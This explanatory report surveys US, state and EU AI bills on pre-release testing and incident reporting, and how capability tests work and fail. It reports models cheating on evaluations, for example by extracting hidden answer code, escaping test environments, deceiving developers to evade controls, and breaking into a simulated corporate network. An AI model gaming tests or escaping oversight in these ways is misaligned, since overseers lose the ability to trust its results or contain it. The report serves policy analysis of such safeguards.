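# Testing requirements and incident protocols in AI legislation

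## Why AI bills pair testing with incident response

Laws and bills on advanced artificial intelligence increasingly place two duties on the companies that build it. The first is to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release and, in some texts, again afterwards. The second is to follow an incident protocol, a fixed procedure for the company and the government to use when something goes badly wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws of this kind. In the US Congress, members of both parties put forward more than half a dozen proposals between September 2025 and November 2026. Some include only one of the two duties, and none has become law.

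### Models, tests and protocols

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most powerful of its time, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had a restricted release in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Most US legal texts define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand good AI processors from the early 2020s, each performing roughly 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to do that much work. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a model of this size, and most laws add heavier duties for large developers.

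A safety test is an attempt to find out what harm an AI model could do and whether its safeguards would prevent it. For example, testers might copy a small company's network onto isolated machines and instruct the model to break in. If it succeeds, they know it has the ability. They then pose as ordinary customers and try to persuade the commercial version, with its filters on, to do the same thing. Both exercises are forms of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. A model with the ability may still be safe enough to sell if its filters block such attempts, but the filters' effectiveness is usually harder to establish than the model's ability.

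An incident protocol applies after an event has happened. One such event is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A thief can run the model on other machines and try to remove its safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, the developer would have to report the theft to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the Secretary of Commerce then found in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend the company's development, release or internal use of it for up to 90 days. Renewing the order would require a new finding. The state laws have no such step, and CSIS found that none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a shutdown provision.

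### The argument for having both

Most safety law relies on correcting faults after accidents reveal them. When a car's brakes fail, investigators trace the fault, the manufacturer recalls the cars, and courts award compensation to the injured. This works tolerably well because each accident involves a small fraction of the cars on the road and the manufacturer can get the cars back.

Frontier AI bills address catastrophic risk, which most US texts define as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A legislature that waits to learn from the first such incident has accepted that harm. Recalling the model afterward may not work either, since a developer cannot take back weights that someone has stolen or that it has published itself. The argument for these bills therefore starts with testing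 models before release.

Illinois legislators set out this reasoning in the findings of SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. They express concern that, without careful diligence and reasonable precaution, advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks through malfunction as well as misuse, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 3261, cited here as filed, is a different bill from SB 315, which Illinois passed.

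In November 2026, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a model before its release.

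The strength of this argument depends on whether the danger is real, which even some opponents of prescriptive regulation partly concede. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal for a light federal law, that there was already enough evidence to believe frontier systems can meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. He added that nobody knows how, when or how far the risks will materialize.

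Testing before release can miss dangerous behavior, partly because any test sample is small compared with mass use. If a hypothetical model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, testers who run 10,000 independent trial conversations have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, because (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 is roughly 0.90. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day with the same model, the dangerous behavior occurs about 1,000 times a day. Testing can also miss problems that arise after release, when customers connect models to tools the testers never had, attackers keep trying for months to get around safeguards, and developers alter the models.

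Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has said that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough." He urged lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting. The model is medicine, where doctors and manufacturers tell the regulator about side effects that appear after a drug is on sale.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Ho in its account of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which shows the gap he had in mind. The bill, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require every frontier developer to submit its models to a Department of Energy testing program. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would update Congress annually, but the bill sets up no standing system for reporting incidents,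 so the department's testers would have no regular way to learn about faults they had missed.

The Illinois findings make the case for incident reporting as a way to monitor what AI does after deployment. They describe timely reports as the means by which government can "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous capabilities as they emerge. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill for a similar reason. The United States has had no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. His bill dates from June 2026, a month before agents built on OpenAI's models breached the Hugging Face platform, which prompted other sponsors to move faster.

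Moran's bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as breaches and safety incidents, so a developer could have to file a report before anyone was harmed. The Federation of American Scientists has argued for a national reporting hub with similar breadth, covering both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm. The proposal borrows its definitions from the OECD, which calls such situations "AI hazards."

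An incident report is of little use, however, if its recipient can't act on it. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include the theft of weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even when no one dies and no building is damaged. An emergency order, by contrast, requires an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. The high bar is defensible, since halting a product that millions of people use is drastic, but it leaves some serious, reportable events outside the bill's emergency power.

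The AI Kill Switch Act, by Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Such an order can contain an incident, but it does not explain why the tests failed to predict it.

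The proposals do less to ensure that lessons from incidents inform later testing. The clearest link between the two was in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 from which the FRONTIER Act later grew. It would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to assess how well a company controls its risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, could demand an extra audit after a critical safety incident. The verifiers might also have to issue a supplementary report when unexpected capabilities cast doubt on an earlier favorable finding.

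The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House Republican bill with a Democratic co-sponsor, takes a looser approach by proposing a board to determine the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, and suggest ways to prevent a repeat. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* notes that the board would have no power to regulate or enforce. Its findings would change a developer's tests only if the developer or another authority acted on them.

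### Objections and replies

Critics of mandatory testing object that the science is too young to carry legal weight. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear. An AI tester can report that a model failed to do something with certain prompts and certain tools in the time available, which is a much weaker statement. A law that made release depend on such results might block harmless models, let dangerous ones through, and freeze this year's methods into statute. Legislators have in fact been cautious about outside testing. CSIS records that New York's legislators began with a requirement for third-party evaluation and dropped it after fierce opposition, and that California's added one in July 2025 and then took it out again. (Opposition from industry may explain this as well as any doubt about method.)

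The objection is a good one against pass-or-fail scores, but it has less force against a duty to test and to disclose how the testing was done. It is also a reason to want incident reports, which are one of the few ways to learn whether a test predicts anything. If a model passes a test and then causes the kind of incident that the test should have ruled out, the test needs improvement. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill makes some allowance for this uncertainty. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to turn the program's results into recommendations for standards, certification or licensing, and the program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

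Ball objects on different grounds in Hyperdimensional, arguing that the law already gives companies a reason to be careful. Common law, the judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue, applies to AI developers. A statute, Section 230, has traditionally protected internet platforms from many suits over what their users post, but Ball argues that it does not protect AI systems in the same way. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a motive to test even if no regulator requires it. Ball allows that liability law may need deep changes in the long run, but expects it to serve well for the next few years.

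The threat of lawsuits does motivate companies, but it is weaker for the harms that frontier bills focus on. No company can pay damages beyond its assets, so the threat stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Lawsuits also need an injured party, and several of the events in the Illinois text injure nobody. If outsiders gain access to a model's weights, or a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, there may be no plaintiff or public record, and the government may not know what the company knows.

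Lawmakers can combine incident reporting with liability rules, and a report written at the time of an event is better evidence in court than a reconstruction years later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for incident reporting, a government power to halt deployment, and liability rules together.

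Ball would supplement lawsuits with mandatory disclosure, which he argues is enough for now. Under his draft Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act, companies that spend heavily on AI research would publish how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. Companies with widely used language models would publish a "model specification," a document describing how they intend the model to behave. The act would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. Ball argues that government rules on how to reduce frontier risk would probably cause more problems than they solve, and that publishing these documents would be a small burden because most frontier developers already write them.

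The Illinois findings partly address this. The legislators acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but said reporting had to be mandatory and standardized because not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Ball would also make publication mandatory, which at least partly addresses that complaint, but his summary of the draft does not include a duty to report particular events. The public could read in a published plan how a company intends to prevent the theft of model weights, but would not learn from it that a theft had occurred. SB 3261 would also have required large developers to comply with their published plans and prohibited them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

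The Trump administration's approach is voluntary rather than disclosure-based. An executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before release, so such testing is more common than laws requiring it. However, a voluntary arrangement covers only the companies that choose to stay in it.

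Until mid-2026, advocates of light regulation largely prevailed. CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, had become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, in September 2024. CSIS also concluded that the kill switch had lost support. But on July 23, 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the federal government suspend a model.

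### The laws and proposals in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Sponsor or source | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Signature September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | New York Legislature | Signature December 2025 | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | Passage by June 2026 | Enacted |
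| EU AI Act | European Union | Adoption 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Passage December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Senate bill, not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft; its sponsors split it into separate bills |
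| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 | Rep. Moran (R) | June 25, 2026 | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | July 23, 2026 | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, revision | Rep. Trahan (D) | November 19, 2026 | Section-by-section summary only |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | July 23, 2026 | In House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Reps. Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | November 10, 2026 | In House committee |
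| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | November 2026 | Outline only |
| Frontier Model Transparency Framework | Anthropic | 2025 | Company proposal without legal force |
| Call for mandatory national safety rules | OpenAI | September 2026 | Company proposal without legal force |

In June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum described Illinois SB 315 as still awaiting the governor's signature, and comparisons from that month treat it as unsigned. By September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois with California and New York among the states that had frontier safety laws.

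The July version of the FRONTIER Act, the only one that is a bill, would block new state duties on the subjects it covers. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that she had not released the revision's full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models. They also report that Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not endorsed it.

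Any federal bill that has not passed will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. To revive a bill, its sponsor must reintroduce the text in the 120th Congress, where it gets a new number and starts over in committee. Rep. Ted Lieu wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the weeks left before the deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). From January, Democrats will control both chambers and the White House will stay Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills on frontier safety but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. The state, European and Korean laws do not depend on the congressional calendar.

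## Which developers are covered and when a test is due

A frontier AI law has to single out a small number of companies before anyone knows how dangerous their models are. Drafters have tried four criteria: the computing power used to build a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI development, and an official finding that a model has dangerous abilities. A company can look up the first three in its own records. An official finding is more closely tied to the danger lawmakers care about, but someone has to test the model first.

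### Compute, money and abilities

Most US drafters first define coverage by the amount of compute used to train a model. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 all cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Utah's HB 286 used the same threshold before it failed in the state Senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A developer has to reserve processors before a training run, so it can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply. The threshold also excludes nearly every business that only uses AI.

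The rule is harder to apply in borderline cases. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and flexible enough to do many different tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences might fall outside that definition however much compute its training used, although it could be relevant to biological weapons.

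The FRONTIER Act counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification. New York's law also counts later changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Without such a rule, a developer could stop the first run just below the threshold and continue training afterward. When a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, a common shortcut called distillation, the small model's total apparently leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

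Many drafters then add a revenue threshold to keep the costlier duties away from start-ups. In SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Both states reached this definition by narrowing earlier texts. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the version of September 5, 2025. New York used a compute-based definition of a large developer until an amendment replaced it with California's figure. The June 2026 draft that the FRONTIER Act developed from also had a $500 million threshold, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

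The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and development spending to sort developers into three tiers, because revenue alone is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory can train powerful models for years on investors' money before it sells much. Revenue is still useful because it is easy to verify and helps indicate whether a company can afford an auditor.

| FRONTIER Act tier (July 2026 text) | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties the tier adds |
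|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department; send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
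| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer must meet all those in the table. The dollar amounts are three-year totals. A company passes the $50 million sales threshold with average sales of about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the state figure, so spending mostly determines which companies fall in the middle tier. Because spending includes the cost of training, security and evaluation, money spent on safety testing also moves a company toward a higher tier.

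A developer must cross both thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own use and sold nothing could spend $20 billion and remain in the lowest tier. Developers in that tier have little duty to test. Their transparency reports must describe any risk assessments made under their frameworks, but only large developers must have a framework. A small developer that made no assessments would apparently have little to report there.

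The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (July 2026) would apply to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 of them. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $56 million, so a model could exceed the 10^26 threshold and stay well below the bill's $100 million threshold. At $4 an hour, the cost is about $111 million, and the model would exceed both.

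The bill would apply to companies that sell outsiders access to such systems, through a hosted service or something similar, if they earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. It would cover these companies whether or not they trained the model themselves. The bill exempts those who offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models based on their capabilities instead. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety, according to Moran's announcement in the Gladewater Mirror. It would consult AI developers, academics, and cybersecurity and national security experts when developing the thresholds. The Act could therefore cover a small model with strong hacking capabilities while excluding a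 very large but harmless one.

The Commerce Department can't designate a model whose abilities it doesn't know about, and the company that does know has no duty to report until Commerce designates the model. A compute threshold avoids this problem, so it would make sense to use compute as a first screen and let officials add smaller models or drop harmless ones as evidence comes in.

### Three invented developers

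Alder, a start-up, trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, below the 10^26 threshold, and releases it. It then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to improve the model's programming, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Alder crosses the threshold two-thirds of the way through this later training. Birch is a well-funded laboratory with modest sales. Cedar is an online retailer that has built its own model, mostly to run its business. All three operate in both California and New York.

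| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Revenue last year | $30 million | $300 million | $40 billion, including $200 million from AI |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $400 million | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
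| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Only if Commerce designates its model | Only if Commerce designates its model | Only if Commerce designates its model |

Alder's position depends partly on what it planned. The September 2025 version of SB 53 also covered a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If Alder had already planned the extra training when it started the first run, it would have been a frontier developer from that point. The FRONTIER Act covers a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. It has no wording about intent, so Alder could argue that its duties began later. If Alder were a university doing academic research, New York would exempt it but California would not, as Morrison Foerster points out.

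Birch spends ten times as much as Alder on development and uses nearly three times as much compute, but the two state laws treat the companies alike because neither earns $500 million a year. Only the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require Birch to publish a framework and hire an auditor. In this case, the bill's combination of a low revenue threshold and a spending threshold is better than the states' single revenue threshold.

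Cedar would be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it because it earns too little from AI. Excluding it is reasonable if a kill switch is meant to protect the customers of a widely sold service, but less reasonable if the worry is loss of control. A model that runs a large retailer's warehouses and payments could do a great deal of damage without bringing in any revenue from outside customers.

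### Why compute thresholds age badly

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency triples every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, a ninth as many. A company that then used 8 × 10^25 operations on a model, as Alder did at first, would get the ability that takes 7.2 × 10^26 operations today, and the model would still be below the threshold. A slower rate would lead to the same result a few years later.

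The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives officials no way to correct for this, because the Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. This restriction fits poorly with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary is supposed to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances usually call for a lower compute threshold.

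The act lets officials raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Raising it may make sense because, as hardware gets cheaper, companies far behind the leaders will train past 10^26, and by then banks, hospitals and governments may have learned to defend themselves against models of that size. That argument doesn't require a ban on lowering the threshold, though Congress may also want to keep for itself any decision to regulate more companies. Under the ban, officials would need new legislation to cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, even if it could do everything that worried Congress in 2026.

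An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust who counted as a covered developer. The September 2025 version instead has the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations to the Legislature, the first by January 1, 2027. The department can recommend covering more or fewer developers, but the Legislature must pass a bill to change the definition.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. They would have to consider both what the systems can do and the burden on small businesses. The bill's $100 million threshold would need updating more than a threshold of 10^26 operations, because falling cloud prices would let developers buy more compute each year while still spending less than $100 million.

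### When an assessment falls due

Few of these texts require a developer to run a specific test on a specific date. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a procedure for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report the results at certain times. The company mostly decides what the assessment contains. The reporting date is therefore in effect the deadline for the assessment, and it determines how long a model can be in use before the assessment is due.

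Suppose Cedar finishes training its model on March 1. Its engineers start using the model the next day, customers get access on August 1, and in October Cedar adds a feature that lets the model operate customers' computers.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all require a developer to publish its main public report by the time it offers a new model to outsiders, so Cedar's report is due by August 1. Anyone can check a release date, and release is the developer's last chance to hold the model back before outsiders begin to probe it. But Cedar may publish its report on release day, which leaves nobody outside the company time to act on it before the model is out. The voluntary scheme in the June executive order is better in this respect because it gives officials time with a model before release.

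By August 1, Cedar's engineers have used the model for five months. They may have connected it to the company's source code and internal network, with fewer filters than customers will get. If the model breaks out of a test environment in April, or a thief copies its weights in May, a report in August is too late to help. California officials cite dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The engineers may also have used the model to help build its successor, and any fault in it could carry over. If Cedar never releases the model, the release report is never due.

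Existing laws regulate internal use mainly through procedural requirements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. These developers must also send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. In California these summaries are confidential, because legislators dropped an earlier plan to make the assessments public.

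A quarterly summary gives officials some information about unreleased models but doesn't delay their use. Cedar's engineers could work with the model for most of a quarter before the state learned anything about it. California also lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing, while the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to agree to the change.

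Some recent proposals would require assessments earlier. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop more advanced ones. If the wait ran from the end of training, Cedar could not use its model for that purpose until April 30 at the earliest. The recommendations that California's governor released on November 18 would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

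Early assessments have drawbacks. Before training there is no model to test, so an assessment can only be a forecast from smaller models and a check on the company's security. During development the model keeps changing, and a result may be out of date within weeks. Engineers also have to use a model to find out what it can do, so a rule on internal use would probably need an exception for testing in isolation. The rule would apply once the company wanted to give the model access to real code, networks or money. The FRONTIER Act already makes a similar distinction for outsiders, since giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment.

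Cedar's October feature would probably count under the FRONTIER Act as a substantial modification, a change large enough to require a new risk assessment. The feature lets the model operate other people's computers, which could make it much more dangerous even though its weights stay the same. The Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, or the release of weights.

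The definition is partly circular, however. A change counts if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, but whether an assessment is needed is what the developer is trying to find out. The definition also fits poorly with the bill's compute rule, which lists reinforcement learning among substantial modifications. Alder could argue that its extra training changed what its model can do but not how the company deploys it. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change counts.

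Wherever the law sets the threshold for retesting, a developer can make several small updates that each stay below it but together change the model a great deal. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last version they fully assessed, instead of with the version just before it.

Testing at fixed intervals catches dangers that arise even when the developer has changed nothing, such as a new way around a model's filters. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act already require a yearly review of the company's framework, which sets out its procedures, but not a yearly test of its models. Illinois will add yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer.

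If reviews are annual, a company may replace its main model before the next one. More frequent reviews cost more and can produce paperwork that nobody reads. The FRONTIER Act sets a sensible compromise for its top tier. The licensed verifier schedules reviews according to the risk, at most six months apart. If it withdraws a favorable finding between reviews, it must tell the developer and the government within seven days.

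The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment after a critical safety incident, but only from a very large developer such as Cedar. Birch and Alder would also have to report such an incident, but the Under Secretary could not use this power to make them reassess their models.

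## What a required test can and cannot show

A developer required to do an assessment, before release or after an incident, has to turn a phrase like "catastrophic risk" into something it can measure. Most testers follow similar steps to do this, and at nearly every step they make a choice that can change the result.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers name a harm, such as a break-in at a well-defended company, then choose tasks that represent it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had planted a route to the target in its earlier simulations, but not in Zero Energy.

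Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research sections, security software on the machines, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. A model starts on one attacking machine with no login credentials. It succeeds if it recovers a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research section.

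Test scores for a single kind of harm can vary a lot between sets of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests by the security company Irregular, the OpenAI model succeeded in 100 percent of attempts at simulated network attacks, 59 percent at long multi-stage scenarios and 52 percent at evasion tasks. A developer could use any one of these sets of tasks to satisfy a law that required only "a cybersecurity test."

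Testers then try hard to bring out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. They give the model software, called scaffolding or a harness, that lets it run commands and keep track of its work, and they allow it ample time and computing power. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

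A full assessment includes runs with safeguards on and runs with them off. AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards off, so its results are better evidence of what a thief could do with stolen weights than of what a subscriber could do.

The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. Testers need to set it beforehand, since a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to find its results acceptable. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. That threshold isn't numerical, so OpenAI used expert judgment as well as automated benchmarks when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. A model can also exceed one threshold but not another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not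 for AI self-improvement.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a model 100 times and it never does the dangerous thing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100. Statisticians usually reject values of p that would give this result less than a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03, so 100 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent.

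Dividing 3 by the number of runs without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so testers need about 3,000 such runs to show a rate below 0.1 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years one after another, though testers can run many at once. A frontier developer could afford this for a few tests, but probably not for every harm and every update.

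Testers may need thousands of runs to show that a failure is rare, but a dozen can be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and the same arithmetic puts its true success rate under those conditions at 78 percent or more. Lawmakers can therefore rely more heavily on a test that finds a problem than on one that finds nothing.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and run each five times, the five attempts at one scenario will tend to end the same way. In the worst case, 500 clean runs provide little more evidence than 100, and the bound is near 3 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

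Test results are a reliable guide to real use only if the tests resemble it, and running the same tests more times cannot fix a mismatch. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publication to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Scores that turn on the tester's choices

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, uses a unit called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

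| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the standard rule and failed under the other two. Either treatment is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task as set, but finding a hole in a test environment is itself a hacking skill. METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

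AI models cheat on tests often enough that lawmakers should expect it. AISI reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6 percent.

Test suites also run out of hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the material during training, so it built a new internal version. The model scored 39 percent on a version without the historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Neither score is exactly wrong, but a regulator who saw only one would get a poor idea of the model.

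AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy test, but two did. When a model solves a whole test, the result shows only its minimum ability and can't distinguish it from a stronger successor.

A model's test result can depend as much on the tools and computing it is given as on the tasks. AISI found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing. Noze gives a starker example from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. OpenAI reported a headline score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while the organization that runs the benchmark reported 63 percent. A threshold of 80 percent would mean little unless the rule also specified the test setup.

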